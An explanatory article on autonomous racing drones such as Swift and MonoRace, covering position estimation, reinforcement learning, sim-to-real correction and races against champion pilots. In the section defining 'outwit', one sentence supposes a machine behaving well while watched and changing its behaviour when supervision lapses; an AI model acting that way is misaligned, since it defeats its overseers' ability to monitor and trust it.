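# Autonomous drones that outfly human pilots, and what they mean for the safety and control of physical AI

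## What it means to outfly or outwit a human pilot

In autonomous drone racing, researchers build small drones that fly a race course without a pilot, and time them against people who fly the same course by remote control. The first competition took place in 2016, and human pilots won comfortably for some years afterwards. Then Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) reported in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that their drone Swift had won most of its races against three champion pilots. The drone described in *MonoRace* (2026) beat three world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in 2025. Engineers now apply related methods to military aircraft and weapons, so it matters exactly what such a machine does better than a person. A drone can fly a course faster than any human without having any software that takes account of other aircraft.

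### The aircraft and the race

A quadrotor, or quadcopter, has four propellers and no rudder or flaps, so it steers only by changing the speeds of its four motors. If all four speed up, it climbs. If the two on one side speed up, it tilts towards the other side and its thrust pulls it that way. Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza (2021) explain in *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* that a human pilot uses two sticks to command the total thrust and how fast the drone should rotate about each of its three axes. A small flight controller on board converts these four commands into motor speeds.

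In a first-person-view (FPV) race, the pilot wears goggles that show live video from a camera on the drone. The course is a series of gates, and the first drone to pass them all in the right order wins. Speeds exceed 100 km/h, and according to Kaufmann and colleagues the drones produce forces of five times their own weight or more. Pilots stand beside the track, so they feel none of the acceleration. *Autonomous Drone Racing*, a 2023 survey by Hanover, Loquercio and colleagues, notes that less than a tenth of a second can decide a race, and that professionals need years to acquire the skill but only minutes to adapt to a new track.

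### From camera to motors

An autonomous drone has to turn camera images into four motor speeds by itself. Most designs first estimate where the drone is (state estimation) and then compute what it should do.

A drone estimates its position and speed mainly from two sensors. An inertial measurement unit measures acceleration and rotation hundreds of times a second. Adding up its readings gives position and speed, but small errors add up too, and within seconds the estimate drifts badly. A camera does not drift like this, but it is slow, usually taking around 30 images a second, and its images blur in fast turns. At 28 m/s, a drone covers almost a metre between images.

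A Kalman filter is a standard way to combine inertial data with camera images. It keeps a running estimate of the drone's position, speed and orientation, and of how uncertain that estimate is. Between images, it updates the estimate using the inertial data, and the uncertainty grows. When the next image yields a position, the filter moves its estimate towards that position, by a large amount if the image is reliable and the estimate is uncertain, but very little if the image is poor. On a race track the gates help, because teams usually have a map of them. A neural network finds a gate's corners in the image, and simple geometry then gives the drone's position relative to that gate.

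The second half of the chain turns the estimate into commands. Older systems computed a path in advance and used a separate controller to follow it, which works until the drone strays from the path. Newer ones use a policy, a learned function (in practice a neural network) that maps the estimated state directly to commands. Swift's policy outputs the same four commands that a human pilot sends. The network in *MonoRace* sets the motors directly, 500 times a second. A few systems also drop the state estimate. The Robotics and Perception Group's *Drone Racing* page presents a drone that goes from pixels to commands, though at no more than 40 km/h.

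Some fast results came from drones that got their position from motion capture instead of estimating it themselves. Motion capture uses fixed cameras around a hall to measure a drone's position almost perfectly. Kaufmann and colleagues call comparisons between such drones and human pilots unfair, because a human pilot sees only the video from the drone's onboard camera.

### Learning to fly in a simulator

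Researchers train most racing policies by reinforcement learning. The policy starts with more or less random settings and flies in a simulator. At each step the simulator returns a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Designers use a stand-in for lap time as the reward, because lap time is known only at the end of the lap, long after the turns that affected it. Swift's policy received reward for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view, which improves the position estimate.

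The training algorithm that recurs in this work is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A batch of simulated flights gives only a noisy indication of which actions were good, and a large change on the strength of one batch can ruin a policy that already flew well. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a way of removing the incentive for large changes. For each action the algorithm compares two quantities and counts the smaller:

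min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

Here *A*, the advantage, estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result in that situation. The ratio *r* is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and the clip function keeps *r* within a narrow band around 1. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose a good action 10% of the time. Raising that to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing, so training proceeds in many small steps. Hanover and colleagues cite a PPO-trained controller for a drone's orientation that beat a carefully tuned conventional one on almost every measure.

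Simulators make this practical, since a crash damages nothing and some of them run millions of drones in parallel. But they don't match the real world exactly. This mismatch is called the reality gap, and *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces it to missing physics, badly measured parameters and approximations in the numerical solver. Racing makes each of these worse. A common drone model ignores drag on the body and treats thrust as proportional to the square of propeller speed, and Hanover and colleagues warn that both assumptions break down at racing speeds. Battery voltage, which affects how fast the motors turn, is hard to model when a racing drone can draw more than 100 amperes. Reinforcement learning also tends to find such errors, because a turn that works only in the simulator earns the same reward as one that would work on a real drone.

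One remedy is domain randomisation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it then located real objects to within 1.5 cm. They reasoned that with enough variety in training, the real world may look to the network like one more variation. For flight, it is more useful to vary the physics, which *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes as the focus of recent work on robots. The simulated drone is a little heavier in one run and has weaker motors in the next, and the policy has to cope with all of them. This probably makes the policy somewhat slower, since it must work on many slightly different drones and so cannot fly any one of them at its exact limit.

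### Three ways to beat a pilot

"Beating a human pilot" can mean at least three things, and the rest of the discussion depends on distinguishing them. The definitions below are provisional and are not established terms from the racing literature.

To *outfly* a pilot is to fly a course faster or more precisely. The two can fly on different days and compare their times. To *outmanoeuvre* a pilot is to gain an advantage by anticipating and responding to what that pilot does, such as blocking the inside line before the opponent turns. To *outwit* people is to win by foreseeing and exploiting their choices, even if they are not in the race. For example, a machine could outwit its supervisor by behaving well while watched and changing its behaviour when it predicted a lapse of attention.

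Most of the published wins are cases of outflying. The standard task is to get through the gates in minimum time, and Hanover and colleagues recommend racing as a benchmark partly because lap time gives a single measure of progress. Even a head-to-head race can be purely a test of speed. Swift raced alongside an opponent, but Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as "unaware of its opponent". It flew for the fastest expected finish whether it was ahead or behind.

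### What a faster reaction is worth

Machines can respond faster than pilots, though it is easy to read too much into this advantage. A drone flying at 28 m/s, roughly the top speed in *MonoRace*, covers 5.6 metres in 0.2 seconds, about the time a person needs to react, but only 5.6 centimetres between commands issued 500 times a second.

That comparison somewhat overstates the drone's advantage, because the gap between commands leaves out the time taken by the camera and the state estimate. Kaufmann and colleagues put the delay between seeing something and acting on it at 40 milliseconds for Swift and 220 for expert pilots. At the same speed, the drone travels 1.1 metres during Swift's delay and 6.2 during a pilot's, which is still a large difference. Anyone supervising such a drone from the ground has the same human delay, plus the time needed to understand the situation.

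The figure for human reaction delay comes from Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza, who put eye-tracking glasses on 21 experienced pilots and had them race in a professional simulator. On average, pilots shifted their gaze 220 milliseconds before they commanded the matching change in flight direction. But they first looked at a gate 1.5 seconds and 16 metres before they reached it. On a track they know, pilots are mostly carrying out turns they prepared earlier, so a slow reaction hurts them only when something unexpected happens.

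A high command rate is not evidence of planning. Human-flown racing drones also have a fast controller, which turns stick commands into motor speeds, and nobody considers that planning. A drone could correct its course 500 times a second while following a badly chosen line, or respond to an opponent's swerve within 40 milliseconds without having anticipated it. Kaufmann and colleagues hypothesize that Swift makes tighter turns because it plans further ahead than human pilots, who think one gate ahead, but this does not follow from the latency figures.

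### The races that the machines lost

Autonomous drones had quick electronics from the start, but these weren't enough to beat human pilots in the early contests. At the first competition, in South Korea in 2016, the winning drone got through 10 of 26 gates in 86 seconds, while a human flew the whole course in 91 seconds.

On 12 October 2017, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California held a timed trial between its own drones and Ken Loo, a professional pilot, at the end of a two-year project funded by Google. According to JPL's video *Drone Race* (2017), the drones tracked their position with cameras and matched it to a preloaded map. They could reach 129 km/h in a straight line but managed only 48 to 64 km/h on the tight warehouse course. Loo averaged 11.1 seconds a lap and the drones 13.9. According to JPL's written account, the two sides began with similar lap times, but Loo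 pulled ahead over dozens of laps as he learned the course. His reflexes can hardly have improved that quickly, so the gain must have come from choosing better lines and flying them more aggressively. The drones repeated the same line every lap, which made them more consistent than Loo, who complained of getting lost when he was tired.

Two years later the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and the Drone Racing League ran AlphaPilot, a season of races for autonomous drones with a million-dollar prize. The runner-up team's paper, *AlphaPilot*, gives the goal as a drone that could one day beat the best human pilot. More than 400 teams applied and nine raced, all with the same 3 kg drone. The first race went badly for nearly everyone. The winners passed two gates, and the eventual champions, MAVLab of Delft University of Technology, passed none, because the show lighting was much brighter than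 the light they had tested in. By the final in Austin, Texas, in December, MAVLab's drone could fly the 74-metre course in 12 seconds. *The Artificial Intelligence behind the winning entry* (De Wagter, Sheth and colleagues, 2021) gives its top speed as 9.19 m/s, about 33 km/h, so the 90 miles per hour (about 145 km/h) in the news report *First Ever Pro Drone Race Gave an A.I.-Piloted Aircraft the $1 Million* (Pressman, 2019) cannot be the drone's speed on that run.

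MAVLab then raced Gabriel Kocher, one of the league's best pilots, and lost clearly. Pressman gives the times as 11 seconds for the machine and 6 for Kocher, while the organisers' report on the contest site HeroX gives 11.5 and 6.9. De Wagter and colleagues themselves report that the machine crashed into the first gate, after the starting position had moved by more than half the distance to that gate, and then flew two runs of 12 seconds each. By every account, the machine took at least two-thirds longer than Kocher. Lockheed Martin's *AlphaPilot AI Drone Innovation Challenge* page confirms that Kocher flew the same model of drone, so the aircraft does not explain the gap. Reaction time does not explain it either, because MAVLab's software allowed for a camera delay of only 0.04 seconds, far shorter than a human's reaction time.

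The Delft drone found the gates with a neural network trained on 2,336 hand-labelled images, but its flying was not learned. It flew using conventional control methods and speed rules that the team had tuned by hand, such as slowing to 5.5 m/s until the drone was lined up. The team had considered reinforcement learning but ruled it out because the official simulator was ready only weeks before the first race and delayed its images by up to half a second. The teams also got too little flight time on the real drone to find the simulator's other errors.

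## Swift, the first drone to beat champion pilots

The runner-up in AlphaPilot was the University of Zurich's Robotics and Perception Group, whose drone also took almost twice as long as a human professional to fly the course. In June 2022 the same group and the chip maker Intel raced Swift against the three champions in an aircraft hangar near Zurich. Swift won 15 of the 25 races. Kaufmann and colleagues published the system in *Nature* a year later, and to their knowledge it was the first mobile robot to perform at world-champion level in a real-world sport. They used reinforcement learning, which the Delft team had ruled out in 2019. A policy trained only in a simulator flew poorly on the real drone, and they credit much of their success to correcting the simulator with data from real flights.

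### How Swift estimates its position

Swift starts with visual-inertial odometry. A commercial camera module follows distinctive points in the surroundings from one image to the next, combines their apparent movement with inertial measurements, and outputs the drone's position, velocity and orientation 100 times a second. Odometry only measures movement since the start of the flight, so an early error remains in every later estimate. Motion blur makes these errors worse at racing speeds, because the module can no longer match points between images.

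Swift uses the gates to correct its odometry. A neural network finds the gates' corners in a greyscale image shrunk to 384 × 384 pixels. The software then matches each gate to the nearest one on its map to work out where the drone is on the track. The network takes 40 milliseconds per image on the drone's computer, so these corrections arrive much less often than the odometry updates.

A Kalman filter joins the two. Swift's filter estimates the drift of the odometry, and the software subtracts that drift from the odometry's position. Between gate fixes the filter assumes that the drift keeps growing at its current rate. When a fix arrives, the difference between the odometry and the fix is a measurement of the drift, and the filter updates its estimate:

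new drift = predicted drift + *K* × (measured drift − predicted drift)

In one dimension, the gain *K* is the prediction's uncertainty divided by the sum of the prediction's and the measurement's uncertainties. If the filter predicts a drift of 20 cm, the gate fix implies 50 cm, and both are equally uncertain, then *K* is one half and the new estimate is 35 cm. The software estimates a fix's uncertainty by recalculating the position 20 times with the gate corners moved slightly and measuring how far the results scatter. The filter does not correct the odometry's orientation estimate, which was already accurate enough.

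### The policy and its reward

Swift's policy receives 31 numbers. Fifteen describe the drone's position, velocity and orientation, twelve give the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone, and four repeat the previous command. The policy is a neural network with two layers of 128 units, which is tiny by current standards. It takes 8 milliseconds to produce a new command, made up of a total thrust and three rotation rates. An open-source flight controller designed for human pilots turns the command into motor speeds.

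At each time step of training, the simulator returned this reward:

*r* = *r*(progress) + *r*(view) + *r*(command) − *r*(crash)

- *r*(progress) = λ₁ × (*d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ), where *d* is the distance to the centre of the next gate.
- *r*(view) = λ₂ × exp(λ₃ × δ⁴), where δ is the angle between the camera's axis and the direction of the next gate's centre, and λ₃ is negative.
- *r*(command) is a small penalty for fast rotation and for abrupt changes from one command to the next.
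- *r*(crash) is 5 if the drone hits a gate or the ground, and otherwise 0.

The progress term rewards the drone only for getting closer to the gate, so a detour adds nothing. A simulated flight lasted at most 1,500 steps, so a faster drone passed more gates and collected more reward. Because of the fourth power, the view term barely changes at small angles but falls steeply at larger ones. The drone loses little reward if the gate drifts from the middle of the image, but it loses most of the bonus if the gate leaves the picture. A crash ended the flight, so the policy lost any reward it could still have collected, in addition to the 5 points.

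Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on 100 simulated drones at once. Each flight began at a randomly chosen gate, so the policy practised the whole track from the start, not just the part before its first crash. Training ran for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The University of Zurich press release *Challenge Accepted* equates this training to a month of flying.

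### Correcting the simulator with 50 seconds of flight

To bridge the gap between simulation and reality, Kaufmann and colleagues measured where their simulator was wrong on this particular track and added those errors to it. They did this instead of using domain randomisation, the usual method, which would have varied the drone's physics during training.

The team first had the simulator-trained policy fly the real drone for three runs, about 50 seconds in all, with motion capture supplying its position. The onboard camera and inertial sensor recorded throughout, so the team had both the drone's true state at every moment and the estimate its own sensors would have produced. The difference is a residual, the part that the existing model fails to predict. The team calculated a second residual for the physics by comparing the drone's real acceleration with the simulated one.

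The two kinds of error needed different models. The physics errors were largely repeatable, meaning that the simulator was wrong by about the same amount whenever the drone was in the same state and at the same thrust. For these the team used nearest-neighbour regression, which finds the five recorded moments most similar to the present one and derives a correction from them. The position errors were partly random, so a single correction would have been misleading. The team modelled them with Gaussian processes, which describe a family of curves consistent with the data. The simulator could draw a new curve for each flight, so the policy practised with realistic drift in its position estimates that differed each time.

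The team trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator, then raced it using only onboard sensors. A second round of recording and retraining changed the lap time by just 0.02 seconds.

To test whether the residual models helped, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with a policy that had no correction, a policy trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller following a precomputed path. With simple physics and perfect position data, all four finished the course, and the conventional controller was the fastest. When the team made either the physics or the position data realistic, only Swift completed a lap. The team accepted that this comparison was not entirely fair, because the simulated position errors came from the same model Swift had trained on, and gave the other three the same error model. They improved, but Swift was still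 the only one that finished reliably.

### Twenty-five races

An outside professional designed the course, which had seven square gates and a 75-metre lap in a space 30 metres long, 30 wide and 8 high. The pilots had a week to practise on it. In each race, two drones started together at a sound signal, and the first to complete three laps won. Both drones weighed 870 grams and could produce thrust of about four times their weight. The pilots' drones carried ballast in place of Swift's computer and camera module. A drone that crashed could continue if it could still fly. If neither drone could continue, the one that had got further won.

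| Pilot | Main title | Races | Swift won | Pilot won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | Drone Racing League world champion, 2019 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | MultiGP world cup winner, twice | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Swiss national champion, three times | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| All | | 25 | 15 | 10 |

Swift won 15 of its 25 races, which is fairly weak evidence that it was the better racer. If two opponents were equally good, a given one would still win at least 15 about one time in five.

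The lap times are better evidence. Swift's fastest race took 17.47 seconds, according to the news site Gizmodo, and Kaufmann and colleagues report that this was half a second faster than the best human time, set by Vanover. Gizmodo and the university's press release both call it a lap time, but it must be the time for three laps, flown at an average of about 46 km/h. Over a single lap, the gap was 0.16 seconds. The team also collected more than 300 laps from each contestant during the week, and Swift's were faster on average and varied less. They varied less partly because Swift always flew as fast as it could, while the pilots chose on each lap whether to push for speed.

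Swift gained time at the start and in tight turns. It left the podium 120 milliseconds before the pilots on average, which could account for roughly a quarter of its half-second lead. Vanover expected the split S to decide the races. In this manoeuvre the drone passes through the upper of two stacked gates, rolls upside down and dives through a half-loop into the lower one. The pilots were faster at the beginning and end of the split S, but Swift was faster overall because it turned more tightly and overshot less. The pilots also turned to face the next gate earlier. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that pilots are used to keeping the gate in view, whereas Swift could fly parts of a turn using its inertial data and other features of the hall.

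Of Swift's ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because Swift was slower. The collisions with opponents follow from the design, since none of the policy's 31 inputs describes another drone. The inputs wouldn't describe a person who walked onto the track either. Vanover said of one race that he "could really feel the turbulence" when trying to keep up, so the human pilots were reacting to Swift even though it couldn't react to them. Swift also couldn't slow down to reduce the risk of a crash when it had a clear lead, as a human pilot can.

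### How comparable the delays are

The delays of 40 milliseconds for Swift and 220 for humans are only roughly comparable. The human figure comes from the eye-tracking study by Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza, which tested pilots other than the three champions, using a 60 Hz monitor. It is also measured from a shift of gaze, whereas Swift's is measured from the sensor. As a rough check, Swift's advantage at the start of the races was 120 milliseconds, compared with the 180 that the two figures imply, although the pilots there were responding to a sound rather than an image.

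Swift also had inertial measurements, while the pilots could not feel their drones accelerate, but the pilots' cameras delivered 120 images a second and Swift's only 30. Overall, the conditions probably favoured the machine somewhat, but far less than in earlier experiments in which motion capture guided the drone during the race itself.

### Why a planned path was slower

The same group also studied why reinforcement learning worked so well here. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning with optimal control, the established approach, in which software uses a mathematical model of the drone to calculate the best commands.

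They tested two forms of optimal control. The first, trajectory tracking, computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and stores where the drone should be at each instant. During the flight, a controller repeatedly calculates the commands that would keep the drone closest to this timetable over the next short stretch, carries out the first command, and calculates again. This technique is called model predictive control. The second, contouring control, tries to advance the drone as far as possible along a planned line while staying close to it, without a timetable. The reinforcement learning policy was trained with a reward much like Swift's, for progress towards the next gate, and had no timetable or planned line to follow.

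All three flew a course designed by Gabriel Kocher, the pilot who had beaten the Delft drone in 2019. Each made 50 attempts in simulation from different starting positions. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful attempts.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
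| Realistic simulator | no success | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone, with motion capture | no success | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method when its model was nearly right, but it failed when the model was less accurate. The fastest possible flight uses all the thrust the motors can give, leaving none to correct errors. The planned trajectory also sets where the drone should be at each moment. If a weak battery makes the drone late, its target position keeps moving, and the controller may cut a corner or attempt an impossible manoeuvre to catch up. On the real drone, trajectory tracking caused a crash immediately after launch. Earlier researchers had made it work by planning for less thrust than the motors could deliver, which raised the lap time to 6.12 seconds.

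These results could mean that reinforcement learning is better at finding solutions, or that it was solving a better problem. Song and colleagues ran two experiments to find out which. In one, they used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the conventional controller's task of staying close to the timetable. The policy followed the timetable less accurately than model predictive control did, and both failed in the realistic simulator, so reinforcement learning was not better at finding solutions.

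In the other experiment, they kept the learning algorithm and changed the task. One policy learned to follow the timetable and the other to make progress through the gates, both without domain randomisation. Both flew well in the simple simulator. In the realistic one, the policy trained to follow the timetable failed, while the other passed every gate because it had learned to leave more room at the edges. The authors conclude that reinforcement learning won because "it optimizes a better objective". Conventional controllers need a smooth, simple goal that a computer can optimise in milliseconds, so engineers give them a path to follow instead of the goal of winning the race. Reinforcement learning optimises before the flight and can use a goal much closer to winning.

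This explanation for the failure of trajectory tracking is convincing, since only the objective changed in the second experiment. Song and colleagues' policy coped with realistic physics without a residual model, while the uncorrected policies tested by Kaufmann and colleagues failed as soon as the physics changed. Differences in the training set-ups may explain this. But the contrast suggests that Swift's more important correction may have been the one for errors in the position estimate, since a drone guided by motion capture has almost no such errors.

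The learned policy reached 108 km/h and accelerated at more than 12 g on a lighter drone with thrust 12 times its weight. In June 2022 it also beat Vanover, Bitmatta and Schaepper in time trials on a course Schaepper had designed. These records are separate from Swift's. A motion-capture system tracked the drone, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains how it could fly so close to the gates.

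Conventional control has since improved. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), Green, Xing and colleagues report a time of 5.38 seconds for a newer form of contouring control on a split S course, against 5.42 for their own learned policy, which had not trained on that course. A policy trained for the course would probably still be faster than the conventional controller. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on car racing, calls reinforcement learning the strongest approach demonstrated for driving at the limit of control, but Swift is one of its main examples, so the paper is not independent support.

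Green and colleagues also found that policies trained on a single track had in effect memorised one flight path. When they added a gate to a figure-of-eight course, directly on the line a policy trained there already flew, the drone did not need to change its path, but it passed through the new gate and then crashed. A policy trained on another course turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new one because its training track had gone right at that point. The policies could correct small deviations from the memorised path, which a rigid timetable does not allow, but they had not learned to race in general.

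### What later work has changed

Swift depended even more heavily on its track. It needed a map of the gates, its policy was trained on that one layout, and its residual models were built from data from flights there. The human pilots had also practised on the track, but even inexperienced pilots can usually get round an unfamiliar course on their first attempt without crashing.

Later work has partly removed this limit. In *Environment as Policy*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024) trained a single policy on track layouts that a second algorithm kept adjusting to be difficult but achievable, then flew it on several real tracks it had not trained on. Green and colleagues trained a policy on many computer-generated tracks in parallel, replacing each track when the policy stopped improving on it. In their simulations, their policy succeeded on 69.8% of attempts on unseen tracks, compared with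 2.4% for the method of Wang and colleagues and 0% for single-track policies. On a real drone, it completed all four test tracks every time.

In simulation, the general policy was 14.5% slower on average than policies trained for each track, and on one track its lap took 37% longer. A team that knows the course in advance can train the general policy further on that track, which took less than a quarter of the usual iterations and gave slightly better lap times than training from scratch. The general policy succeeds on about 70% of unseen tracks, still well short of what human pilots manage. The ability to fly new tracks is also not yet standard. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) presents a policy that avoids randomly placed obstacles and tolerates small shifts in the gates, but fails on new layouts.

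Swift raced without motion capture, but its team needed it beforehand to record the drone's true positions for the residual models. A team that cannot install cameras around a venue could not have prepared Swift this way. The Abu Dhabi races later showed that a drone could beat champions without motion capture, although Green and colleagues still name reducing the need for it as an important next step.

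Changes in lighting remain a problem. Swift's gate detector relied on the hall looking as it had during training, and the university reports that the drone failed when there was too much light. Kaufmann and colleagues proposed training the detector and the position-error model in more varied conditions. In 2026 Green and colleagues still listed changing light, motion blur and partly hidden gates among the obstacles to safety-critical use, and called for provably safe backup controllers.

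The Zurich group also appears not to have solved recovery after a crash in its racing work. Human pilots can hit something at full speed and, if the drone still works, finish the race. Swift's training flights ended on impact, so its policy never practiced recovering. Later researchers have given racing drones information about their opponents, which addresses the other main cause of Swift's collisions.

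## The Abu Dhabi races of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, a drone from MAVLab, the Delft team that had lost clearly to Gabriel Kocher in 2019, won a knockout tournament against human pilots in Abu Dhabi. It used no motion capture at any stage and raced on a track that the organisers had built. Nine months later, at the next championship, the human pilot Minchan Kim beat another team's drone by five heats to four. The fastest drones in both years crashed often enough to give a careful opponent a chance, which helps reconcile the two results.

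Sources disagree about the date of the first event. MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First* gives Saturday 14 April 2025, but that day was a Monday. The team's paper, *MonoRace*, gives 11 and 12 April, as does *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by MRS, a Prague robotics group that also competed. The journal *Science Robotics* published a paper on the MonoRace system in October 2026.

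### The rules in 2025

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) organised the championship with the Drone Champions League, which runs races for human pilots. The prize pool was a million dollars. Every team flew the same 966-gram drone, which carried a single camera and an inertial measurement unit. The camera had a rolling shutter, which records an image line by line, so fast turns distort the picture. Swift had relied on a stereo camera module that estimated its own movement.

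The organisers banned all outside positioning aids and didn't let the teams measure the track precisely, and the hall had no motion capture system. However, MonoRace had a map of the gates, and according to MRS the teams received track maps in advance. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* therefore wrongly states that the drone flew without a preloaded map.

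The course had 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and it included a split S. The championship had four events:

- a time trial over two laps, called the Grand Challenge
- a knockout tournament between the best autonomous drones and the best human pilots
- a race between four autonomous drones
- a drag race along an 83-metre straight

MonoRace won all of these except the four-drone race, where it came third. It could not detect other aircraft, and it crashed into a slower drone it was about to lap.

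### Finding the gates with one camera

The drone's camera takes 90 images a second and covers 155 degrees from side to side. Processing every image at full size would take too long, but shrinking the whole image would make distant gates too small to detect. The software instead uses its current estimate of the drone's position to predict where the next gates should appear, and crops a square of 384 × 384 pixels around them. It shrinks the image only when the gates don't fit. On the team's three fastest successful flights, this method found 36% more gate corners than shrinking every image would have. However, a badly wrong position estimate could make the software crop the wrong part of the image.

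A neural network called GateNet then labels every pixel in the square as gate or background, a task called segmentation. The network first condenses the image, which helps it recognise a gate from its overall shape, and then restores the resolution using fine detail saved from its earlier layers. The team trained it on a mix of synthetic and real images, in a ratio of seven to one. They made the synthetic images by pasting distorted pictures of gates onto scenes such as warehouses and car parks, then varying the colours and brightness and adding blur. The varied brightness was important to the team because their drone had failed under the show lighting at the first AlphaPilot race.

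The position calculation needs the exact corners of a gate, but corners are often rounded or missing in the segmented image. The team's corner finder detects the gate's straight edges, extends them, and takes the points where they cross. This locates a damaged corner correctly as long as enough of its two edges is visible. The software compares each candidate corner with the expected corners. It also checks that a single shift, rotation and change of scale fits most of the matches, and discards the candidates that don't fit.

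A drone can calculate its camera's position and orientation from at least four corners whose real positions are on the map. Swift's software made this calculation separately for each gate. MonoRace combines the corners of two gates when it can, because a view of two gates at different distances makes it easier to tell a sideways movement from a rotation. Confusing the two causes larger position errors at long range. At 20 metres from a gate, an error of 2 degrees in the drone's orientation shifts its calculated position by 70 centimetres, almost half the width of the opening. For distant gates, MonoRace therefore uses the orientation from its filter and takes only the distance and direction from the image.

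The filter must also know how far to trust each result. The team gave each position fix this uncertainty:

σ² = 0.02 × *d*² / (*N*c² × *N*g)

Here *d* is the distance to the gate in metres, *N*c the number of corners and *N*g the number of gates. A fix from four corners of one gate 10 metres away has an uncertainty of about 35 centimetres. A fix from eight corners 2 metres away has an uncertainty of 3.5 centimetres, so the filter moves its estimate much further towards it.

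Each image also arrives late. The software corrects its estimate for the moment the camera took the picture, then recalculates all later estimates from the stored inertial data. In a simulation with a 17-millisecond image delay, this reduced the typical position error from 29 to 10 centimetres.

### When the accelerometer fails

Between images, the filter relies on the accelerometer, which on this drone could measure up to 16 g. The propellers produced a thrust of up to 7 times the drone's weight, and the shaking of the frame pushed the readings over the limit, saturating the sensor. A saturated sensor often gives erratic readings instead of staying at its maximum value. These errors quickly made the filter's estimate useless and caused several drones to crash. This happened mostly in the split S.

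The solution was to calculate what the accelerometer ought to show. The simulator used for training already contained a model that predicts the drone's acceleration from its motor speeds and motion. The team ran this model on board and compared its prediction with the measurement:

| *a*(model) − *a*(measured) | > 22 m/s²

When the difference exceeds this threshold, about 2.2 g, the filter uses the model's acceleration instead of the sensor's. It also increases its uncertainty, so the next good camera fix has more influence. The model is less accurate than a working accelerometer but far better than a failed one.

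The network that won the time trial completed two of four flights without this correction and all three with it. This is a small sample, since a drone that crashed on a quarter of its flights would still complete three in a row 42% of the time. The recordings of the earlier crashes provide better evidence. When the team replayed one through the corrected filter, the new estimate showed the drone heading into the gate it had hit.

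### Calibrating the camera from flight recordings

The software also needs the exact angle of the camera relative to the drone. The camera sat on a flexible plastic mount, and this angle changed after every impact or repair. Without motion capture, the team had to find the new angle from the drone's own recordings.

Their method uses the gates as a reference. For each image in a recording, the software takes the estimated position of the drone and the map, and draws where the gates should appear. It then measures how well this drawing overlaps with the gates that GateNet found:

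overlap score = area covered by both / area covered by either

If the two areas each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the score is 80 divided by 120, or 0.67. A wrong camera angle shifts the drawing and lowers the score. An optimisation program tries different angles, using the results so far to choose the next ones, and stops after 40 attempts.

In a test on real flight data, the team started with all three camera angles 2 degrees away from a conventional calibration. The program raised the average score from 0.64 to 0.78 and came within about 1 degree of the conventional result. During the competition, the team could therefore repair a drone, fly it round the track with one of their more careful networks, and calibrate the camera from that flight. The method assumes the map is correct, so if a gate stood slightly out of place, the program might adjust the camera angle to compensate.

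### A network that controls the motors directly

MonoRace's policy is a neural network of three layers with 64 units each. It receives 24 numbers describing the drone's motion, its position relative to the current gate, and the location of the next gate. By a simple count, it has only about 10,000 adjustable values. It runs on the drone's flight controller, a small, cheap chip. These modest hardware needs are relevant to any attempt to regulate such systems through computing power.

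The four outputs go straight to the motors, 500 times a second. Swift used a conventional controller to set the motor speeds. That controller becomes unpredictable when the motors are close to their limits, as they are much of the time in a racing drone. Removing it let the team use the motors' full range, and a command can change from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds.

The idea came from the European Space Agency, where engineers wanted a spacecraft to plan and control its own manoeuvres with a single network. According to ESA (2025), the researchers first trained these networks to imitate mathematically optimal flights. This worked in simulation, but real drones crashed, and improving the model never eliminated the difference between simulation and real flight. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning.

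Unlike Swift's developers, the Delft team used domain randomisation. Most of the competition networks trained on simulated drones whose physical properties differed by 40 to 50% from the measured values. This suited an event where a team might have to change drones or fly a damaged one. On the fastest lap, the measured forces mostly stayed within a 30% range around the model, and the drone remained stable when they went outside it.

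An early policy switched the motors almost constantly between minimum and maximum power, which was harmless in simulation but overheated the real motors. The team added a training penalty for large changes in the commands.

### Fast networks and reliable ones

The team prepared several networks and named each after its best time on the track. M23 flew the two laps in about 23 seconds, and M16 in about 16. M23 completed 88% of its 43 flights, and most of its failures involved hardware or development work. M17 completed five of its seven flights.

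Much of the difference came from the safety margins in training. The simulator treated the drone as a point, so the team made the simulated gates much smaller than the real ones to leave room for the drone's body and for errors. M23 trained with openings 40 centimetres wide, which forced it to fly close to the centre of each gate. M16 trained with 55-centimetre openings at most of the gates, so it could cut corners more tightly.

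The simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly. With 30% variation in the drone's properties, every network completed roughly 90% of its simulated flights, including networks that were much less reliable in reality. The simulator left out camera system errors, which caused some of the real crashes.

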